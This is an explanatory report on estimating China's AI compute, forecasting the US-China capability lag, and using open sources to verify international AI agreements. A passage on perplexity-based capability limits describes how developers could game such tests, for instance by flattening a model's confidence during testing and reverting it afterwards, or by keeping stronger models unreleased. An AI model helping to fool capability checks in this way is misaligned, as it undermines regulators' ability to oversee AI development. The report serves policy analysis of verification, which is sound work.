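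In 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this was technically plausible. The model's total size and the number of chips are not enough to repeat the calculation, which also needs the active parameters, the tokens and the hours. But they allow a rough test. If each accelerator was as fast as Huawei's older Ascend 910B and used as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips, the cluster could have done all of V3's pretraining in about a week. So Meituan probably had enough raw computing power. It is harder to judge from outside whether 50,000 Chinese chips could work together reliably for weeks.

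### How many chips China has

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese organisations could use about 2.8 million H100e. The author, Aqib Zakaria, added up four sources:

| Source | H100e | Range | Main uncertainty |
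|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of sales before the 2022 export controls |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Who rents foreign data centres |
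| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another writer, Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing power China would need for all the AI work it does, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their results until both had finished, which makes the agreement mildly reassuring. But Corvino admitted that his method involved more guesswork and that both of them could be wrong in ways that happened to match. One of the estimates had a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the close agreement was partly luck.

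An official Chinese figure offers another check. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). Chinese agencies usually count 16-bit operations. If the figure is based on those, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the total of 1.8 million from Zakaria's first three sources. If it is based on 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000. It is also unclear whether the figure includes smuggled chips.

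Other estimates look lower mainly because they leave out rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites an analysis of customs records that found about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Zakaria's total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI thought the world had, or 9 per cent without rented chips. For comparison, Google owned about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

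Counting chips in H100e can be misleading. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. Each counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow. But the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. Anyone who uses H100e to estimate how many people China's AI services can support will therefore underestimate the H20s' contribution.

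### Smuggled and rented chips

The main estimates of chip smuggling come from three groups. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria built on that figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two approaches and estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

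One approach tracks chips that leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the 282,000. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Few of the allegations have been proved in court, and some of the missing chips may not have gone to China.

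The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If cases totalling 300,000 H100e were all genuine, the full amount smuggled would be 375,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent.

The other approach starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists had found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a likely volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the first approach. The ranges overlap so widely that the two estimates were unlikely to disagree.

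Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute is 47 per cent higher than Zakaria's, but its count of chips is only 23 per cent higher. The rest of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI thought that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s, while Zakaria assumed more H100s. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

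Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on indictments. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling. Countries can also record different origins for goods that pass through a third port. Some of these servers may already be in the list of alleged cases, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

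Renting is even harder to measure, although American rules generally allow it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100e were available to rent, after subtracting chips that were in China, owned by companies that don't sell cloud services, or reserved for American AI developers. Zakaria's figure for Chinese customers would be about 11 per cent of that. The largest item in his estimate is a group of data centres in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs and ByteDance uses. He asked the four big American cloud companies how much they rent to Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

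Zakaria thought Chinese companies probably could not train large models abroad because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that Chinese rules on exporting user data were a more likely obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger, because during training the chips exchange data constantly with one another but seldom with the engineers. It hardly matters if the engineers are in Beijing when all the chips are in Malaysia.

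### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e because its chips are much faster. Huawei's output is thus about a quarter of Nvidia's by number and less than 4 per cent by computing power, so readers will get very different impressions depending on which figure a newspaper reports.

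Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the supply of memory, which it considers the main bottleneck. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. American controls restrict China's supply, and Chinese factories could not yet make much. Epoch AI thinks 750,000 of the chips will use slower memory, 430,000 will use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 80,000 will use other smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM.

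The CIA's economists studied Ryad computers in much the same way, by reasoning from their parts. The method works well if the analyst knows every source of the scarce part. Stockpiles and smuggling make those sources difficult to know for Ascend chips. Separately, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is hard to reconcile with these figures. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's numbers, a hundredfold increase from 2026 would give 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship this year. The council's claim could be true only if it started from a much smaller figure for Huawei or expected Nvidia to grow extraordinarily fast. Its broader point, that Huawei is unlikely to catch up soon, doesn't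 depend on this comparison.

### Measuring data centres from above

Chips produce heat, and modern AI data centres need so much cooling that most of the cooling equipment sits outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's data-centre project uses this equipment to estimate how many chips a site contains. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite searches, then buy detailed images and count the cooling units and fans. They use product specifications to estimate how much heat units of each type and size can remove, and from that the electrical power of the computers. Dividing this power by the amount each chip and its supporting equipment needs gives an estimate of the number of chips.

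At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Other estimates were less exact, ranging from 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit these reference cases, so the comparisons tend to overstate the model's accuracy. Its own analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

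Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

Images can still expose a false or premature claim. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company's data centre in Memphis, had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI published an image showing only about 350 megawatts of cooling (reported in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). By late November 2026 Epoch AI put the site at 1,246 megawatts. Chinese analysts can buy the same images and use them to check American announcements.

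Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, and coverage of China has been poor for years. The Federal Reserve (2026), using an older Epoch AI database that covered 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, treated the Chinese figures as a minimum and left China out of its chart of planned projects for lack of information. Researchers usually have fewer documents for Chinese sites than for American ones. American local governments often publish permits that list a data centre's backup generators, and researchers had six separate sources for the power of one site in Abilene, Texas.

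The most detailed Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) describe in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, and estimated that four buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of computers. Three of the four seemed to be running by August. Satellite images showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower at one building, and coloured blurs around some fans. A moving fan leaves this kind of blur because a satellite can record different colours a fraction of a second apart.

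Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the three working buildings have 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The estimate multiplies the buildings' capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the area. Epoch inferred which chips Huawei had installed from its own estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months for delivery, so the result can't serve as an independent check on those estimates. The images support the power figure but don't show which chips are installed. If the same 170 megawatts ran Nvidia B200s, at about a kilowatt per chip before overheads, the campus would have roughly 240,000 H100e. Huawei has good reason to fill its own data centre with its own chips, but the same assumption would be much less safe for a Chinese company that buys from several suppliers.

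Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger had 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. The share fell to about 5.5 per cent after Epoch AI updated its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e. Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Because a site close to the size of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide, this is decent evidence that China had none. It is much weaker evidence about the country's total computing power, because Horinger holds less than 5 per cent of the 1.8 million H100e thought to be in China, and much of the rest could be in ordinary-looking buildings of under 100 megawatts. Soviet missile complexes were much easier to count because they did not look like ordinary buildings.

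### Forecasts from compute

A forecaster can estimate how many years a shortage of chips puts a country behind. If one country has R times as much compute as another, and compute in both grows by a factor of g each year, the second will reach the first's present level in log R ÷ log g years. With a tenfold gap and compute that triples every year, the lag is about 2.1 years.

The calculation leaves out efficiency gains, which keep reducing the compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, the lag shrinks to log *R* ÷ log (*g* × *a*). The table below applies both formulas to Epoch AI's figures, assuming for illustration that efficiency triples each year and that Chinese developers benefit immediately from every improvement.

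| What the forecaster compares | American advantage | Annual growth | Lag from chips alone | Lag with efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in each country | 7 times | 3 times | 22 months | 11 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 times | 2.5 times | 43 months | 19 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 18 times | 3.3 times | 29 months | 15 months |

(The growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI's *AI chips* and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.)

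CAISI, UK AISI and others measured lags of four to eight months in 2026. Every forecast based on chips alone is much too long, and the forecasts that include efficiency gains are still too long. Rented chips may explain part of the remaining difference. If China's total is 2.8 million H100e instead of 10 per cent of the world's, the American advantage falls to about five times and the lag with efficiency gains falls to nine months, which is close to the measured range. Assuming that efficiency only doubles each year gives 11 months instead, and nobody knows the right rate well enough to choose between the two estimates.

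DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that efficiency gains can be large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, has 11 times as many active parameters and used slightly more training data, so training it took more than 11 times as much compute. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 performed better than any other open model. The comparison exaggerates how far the whole field advanced in those five months, because Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at DeepSeek's chips could have badly underestimated its model.

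National chip totals are also a poor guide to any one training run. If the chips thought to be in China could somehow all work together, they could supply V3's pretraining chip-hours in about 90 minutes. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were less than 2 per cent of the H800s that Chinese customers had bought legally. A country short of chips can still have enough for one very large run while many other companies go without.

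The most recent projection of a growing gap, made by Ahmed in late November, puts it at up to nine months. He also points to the state of China's own chips and software. A nine-month gap would be only one month longer than CAISI measured in May and well within Epoch AI's range for 2023 to 2025, so the gap could reach nine months without any new effect from the controls.

Forecasts of a long lag, such as Schmidt's in 2024, proved wrong, and so have forecasts of chip supply. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported Huawei target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made twice that many that year. The two figures may not cover the same models, but a forecaster who relied on the target could have badly underestimated Huawei's output.

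The next few years could reasonably be different. When the controls began, Chinese companies could still buy slightly weakened chips such as the H800, and Huawei stockpiled foreign memory and processors. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Past forecasts may have been wrong only about how long the controls would take to work. However, a forecaster could use the same argument to explain away any number of failures by moving the date.

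The forecasts depend on American export policy as well as Chinese chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sale would add 3 million H100e to a stock of about 1.8 million, and this addition is larger than the whole range of uncertainty about smuggling. Zakaria left pending H200 orders out of his estimate because nobody yet knew whether the two governments would allow them.

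A shortage of chips may limit how much AI a country can use before it limits how good its best model is. A model is trained once, but it needs computing power every time a customer uses it or an AI agent writes code or runs an experiment. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, a benchmark would show no gap, although the country with more copies could get much more research done. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research should therefore estimate how many chips each country can spare for running agents, as well as the size of its next training run.

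## Using open sources to verify an agreement on AI

The estimate that Chinese organisations have between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100 equivalents is precise enough for a forecaster to use. But if China had agreed to a limit of 3 million, the estimate would be almost useless to an inspector, because the range includes both full compliance and a large breach.

Better estimates would solve only part of the problem, because a government that breaks a limit will try to hide the signs. An accuser also has to persuade allies, the other parties and often the public, some of whom would rather not believe the accusation.

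### Literature searches in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has used scientific papers for years to check an agreement. Its inspectors verify that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Until the early 1990s they mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a site they had been visiting, and the agency began to look much harder for undeclared work.

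The IAEA looks at papers and patents, among other sources. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014), from an IAEA symposium, explains that they help analysts understand what technology is available, which the analysts can then compare with the government's declarations. If a chemist reports dissolving irradiated uranium, somebody must have had uranium, a reactor and a suitable laboratory. If the government has declared no such work, the agency can ask about it specifically.

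This happened in Egypt in 2004. Agency analysts found papers by current and former staff of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority that pointed to undeclared material and experiments. The agency followed them up and reported its findings in February 2005. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, lists what Egypt had failed to declare:

- 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making uranium metal
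- 3 kilograms of uranium metal
- 9.5 kilograms of imported thorium compounds
- Fuel rods with uranium enriched to 10 per cent, some of which scientists had used in undeclared experiments
- Uranium and thorium samples that scientists had irradiated and then dissolved in three laboratories

The tetrafluoride contained only about 51 kilograms of uranium, roughly 0.5 per cent of the ten tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA treats as significant for making one bomb. The literature search had therefore found work too small in scale for satellites to detect.

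The agency called the failures "a matter of concern" but found no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association. Egypt cooperated and blamed differing interpretations of its obligations. It told the agency in 2004 that its nuclear authority lacked the power to control all of Egypt's nuclear work. After a presidential decree strengthened the authority in 2006, its officials searched the whole country and found more unreported material (Trade Arabia's *Enriched uranium traces found in Egypt*). In its safeguards report for 2008, the agency told its member states that the issues it had raised in 2005 were no longer outstanding.

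Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, was not satisfied. The agency had not published the results of its sampling or explained how Egypt had accounted for its past work. Inspectors had also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, Egypt's main nuclear research centre, in 2007 and 2008. Egypt suggested that contaminated transport containers had brought them in, but the agency had not identified their source. Goldschmidt saw no grounds for concluding that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations, but he complained that the agency's apparent reluctance to report promptly and fully damaged its credibility.

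The papers started the investigation, but the agency needed Egyptian records, visits and samples to take it further, and it took about four years to close the case. The case is also weak evidence that a literature search would catch a determined cheat, because the Egyptian scientists had published under their own names, which people in a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to do.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one as possible guides for AI. Literature searches would be easy to copy. Environmental sampling would be much harder, because a training run leaves no particles for an inspector to collect.

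### Treaties built around what satellites could see

In 1972, when neither side would accept inspectors, American and Soviet negotiators relied on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites. In the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement on offensive missiles, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or impede them through deliberate concealment.

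The negotiators also made the interim agreement easier to verify by limiting missile launchers, because satellites could count silos but not spare missiles in a warehouse or warheads inside a nose cone. This choice left a large gap, since both countries could put more warheads on each missile.

Even a clear sighting did not settle an argument quickly. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The missile-defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit that it broke the treaty until October 1989, six years after the satellites found it.

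### What an AI agreement might limit

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describe ideal verification as showing one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. In their main report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) analyse several possible agreements and think that states could verify many of them, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

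That conclusion covers inspections and special equipment as well as open sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups by how much cooperation they need: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for the chips themselves. The paper calls the first group national technical means, but it uses the term more broadly than the Cold War treaties did, including whistleblowers and customs data.

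Only part of that first group is open to the public. The table shows what an outsider without special access could hope to see.

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders could observe | How a government could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Power supplies and cooling at large sites, and developers' own reports | Use smaller sites or train for longer |
| Chips | Factories, sales and trade records | Smuggle chips, or store them before the count begins |
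| Capabilities | Tests of released models | Keep the best model private |
| Kinds of research | Papers, patents and job advertisements | Use a small team that does not publish |

Training compute is the most common basis for a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models and security. Anyone trying to cheat would not declare a training run above the threshold. Whether outsiders noticed would depend heavily on where negotiators had set it.

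At the speed DeepSeek reported for its chips, and allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its cooling and other equipment, a 90-day run at various thresholds would need roughly the following:

| Threshold | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 375 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,750 | 5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 37,500 | 50 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 375,000 | 500 megawatts |

A 500-megawatt site would be very hard to hide, but a 50-megawatt one could look like any other data centre, and the chips needed to reach the lowest threshold would fit in part of an ordinary building. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so governments could not use satellite images to enforce a limit meant to stop models like it.

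Breaches would become harder to detect over time, because the parties would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to prevent the same capability as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is a 90-day run on 14,000 chips using about 20 megawatts. A developer could also spread one run over several sites, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* says could make verification harder.

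Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are being used for, because a data center gives off heat whether its chips are training a prohibited model or running a model for customers.

Counting chips avoids that difficulty, but the counts are too uncertain to enforce a strict limit. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone is more than 600 times the size of the cluster that trained V3. Open sources would be more useful for spotting a new chip factory or a sudden rise in imports.

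The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has published more detailed proposals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could check each other's claims under three example policies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how developers use them, and what the resulting models can do. Many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections could often take their place. Open sources can help most with finding the chips and hardly at all with learning how developers use them.

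MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also restrict some kinds of AI research, which is probably the hardest limit to check from outside. Once the ban began, researchers who obeyed it and those who secretly broke it would both stop publishing on the banned subjects, so analysts could not tell them apart by the absence of papers. The first tests of a new training method may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. Analysts could track where leading specialists went to work, but one who moved to a state laboratory might be doing legal work there.

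MIRI combines the research ban with a limit on training, which helps somewhat. A secret discovery is less dangerous if nobody can use it in a very large training run without being noticed. But the most worrying discovery would be one that made large runs unnecessary, and the limit would not cover that case.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Negotiators could limit what models can do instead of how developers make them. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

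Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A better model might give each correct token a probability of one in three, for a perplexity of 3. Because better models have lower perplexity, an agreement would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain figure.

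The perplexity test suits an inspector because it is cheap, needs no human marking and can use text written after the model finished training. But comparing models requires a common unit, because perplexity is usually measured per token and models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, e^−500, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring the prediction error per character would remove this difference.

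Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

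A company could cheat by making all of a model's predictions less confident, which would normally raise a strong model's perplexity without changing which token is most likely. It could then change the setting back after the test. An inspector with full access might notice, but an outsider who can only send the model questions over the internet usually sees few or none of the probabilities.

Companies now want high scores, so CAISI and other testers guard against exaggeration. Under a capability limit, companies would want their models to look weak. Testers could prove that a released model was above the limit, but a low score would not prove that the company had nothing better. For example, the unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography would not have appeared in any public test.

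Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. Perplexity could still be useful alongside private tests of hacking or research ability, because a company would find it harder to cheat on several different tests.

### Independent sources and false alarms

An inspector can make up for weak sources by combining several, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose satellite images, trade records and former employees would each reveal a breach half the time. If they are independent, all three would miss 12.5 per cent of breaches (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and at least one would reveal the other 87.5 per cent.

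Suppose that three research groups each detect half of all breaches, but all start from the same chip data. Each group has a 98 per cent chance of finding a breach that appears in the data and a 2 per cent chance of finding one that does not. Together they catch only about 53 per cent of breaches. The second and third groups add almost nothing, although a minister might find three matching reports very convincing.

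Current estimates of Chinese computing power often share data in this way. Zakaria's smuggling figure builds on the one from CNAS, and Epoch AI used its own estimates of Huawei's sales to decide which chips were at Horinger. These are sensible ways to make an estimate, but they would be a poor reason to treat the results as independent evidence against a government.

Adding sources also adds false alarms. The next table assumes that each source gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without a breach, and that a breach occurs in one year out of 20.

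| Rule for raising an alarm | Breaches caught | False alarms in years without a breach | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source reports a breach | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| Any of three independent sources reports one | 87.5% | 14% | 24% |
| At least two of three independent sources report one | 50% | 0.7% | 78% |

With these numbers, a government that made a public accusation whenever one of the three sources reported a breach would be wrong about three times out of four. If it waited for two to agree, it would usually be right but would miss half the breaches. It should therefore ask a question or request a visit after one report, but make an accusation only after at least two that do not depend on the same data.

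Using open sources to verify an agreement on AI only works if the other side allows visits. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found mostly empty tunnels. Without the visit, the suspicion could have lasted for years. If an agreement on AI offered no way to resolve such suspicions, every false alarm would damage trust.

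Some false alarms in AI would come from honest mistakes, such as taking a large weather-forecasting computer for a secret training cluster, but others could be deliberate. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for another IAEA symposium, warns that false information could compromise open-source analysis, including that of scientific literature. A third country that wanted the agreement to collapse could forge a procurement notice or plant a paper. Analysts should therefore be especially careful with a document they cannot trace to its original publisher, even if three newspapers have reported it.

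### How monitoring affects openness

The best argument for open monitoring is that a government can share the evidence. An agency that relies on a spy or a secret satellite may have to choose between convincing others and protecting its source. But anyone can buy a commercial image of a data centre and check the number of cooling towers.

Inspectors can also use open evidence to decide where to go. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group named a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and that December an American research institute published commercial satellite images of it. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and found a uranium enrichment plant. The group may have had help from an intelligence service, so the discovery may not have come from open sources alone. But the public images made it much harder for Iran to refuse to answer questions about the site.

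However, a country that knows others are reading its publications may publish less, as China's restrictions on its databases suggest. An agreement would give China a stronger reason to close sources, and it could truthfully say that it was protecting commercial secrets. Researchers elsewhere would lose useful science as well as evidence of compliance.

Arms control treaties can partly prevent countries from hiding the information needed to verify them. In the 1970s the Soviet Union encrypted more of the missile telemetry that American stations had been intercepting. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally came into force, banned encryption that impeded verification. The START treaty of 1991 required both countries to broadcast most of their telemetry unencrypted and give each other recordings.

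An AI agreement could require each country to publish the monthly power use of every large data centre, or to keep certain procurement and customs records open. These rules would be easier to enforce than a general duty to publish research, because other countries would notice a missing monthly figure more easily than an unpublished paper. Governments could still falsify the figures, but they would risk large lies being exposed by satellite images and electricity records.

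Such a rule would also make the exchange fairer. At present, Chinese analysts can check American data centres more easily than American analysts can check Chinese ones. If the parties relied only on information that is already public, the more open country would reveal more and would have a reason to become less open.

### The state of the talks between the United States and China

The US and China have not yet agreed on any limit that would need this kind of checking. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a second. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said then that the countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

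During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Their statements were nearly identical, but the Americans called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese promised it "in" November (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

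*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested what the November talks might cover. The two sides would first have to define a serious risk and a severe loss of control. They would also need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report one. Agreeing on these details would make it possible for each side to check whether the other was keeping its promise.

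Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods would make any later capability limit easier to verify, because the parties would at least agree on how to measure a model.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Open sources could hardly verify that either side was complying. A weapon that waits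 for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and an army could change from one to the other with a software update. Procurement notices might show that an army had asked for a fully autonomous system, but not how it would use the system in a war.

That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. This may slow Chinese developers, but it could also make their computing power harder to count. The American companies that own many of the rented chips know who uses them and could be required to report it, but they would know nothing about chips in a Chinese company's own building.

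Open sources could help check the incident channel more than any other part of these agreements. Security researchers, journalists and customers often discover AI incidents, and a government could compare their findings with the other side's reports. The public could not make that comparison unless the two governments published a list of the reports, even one that gave only the dates.
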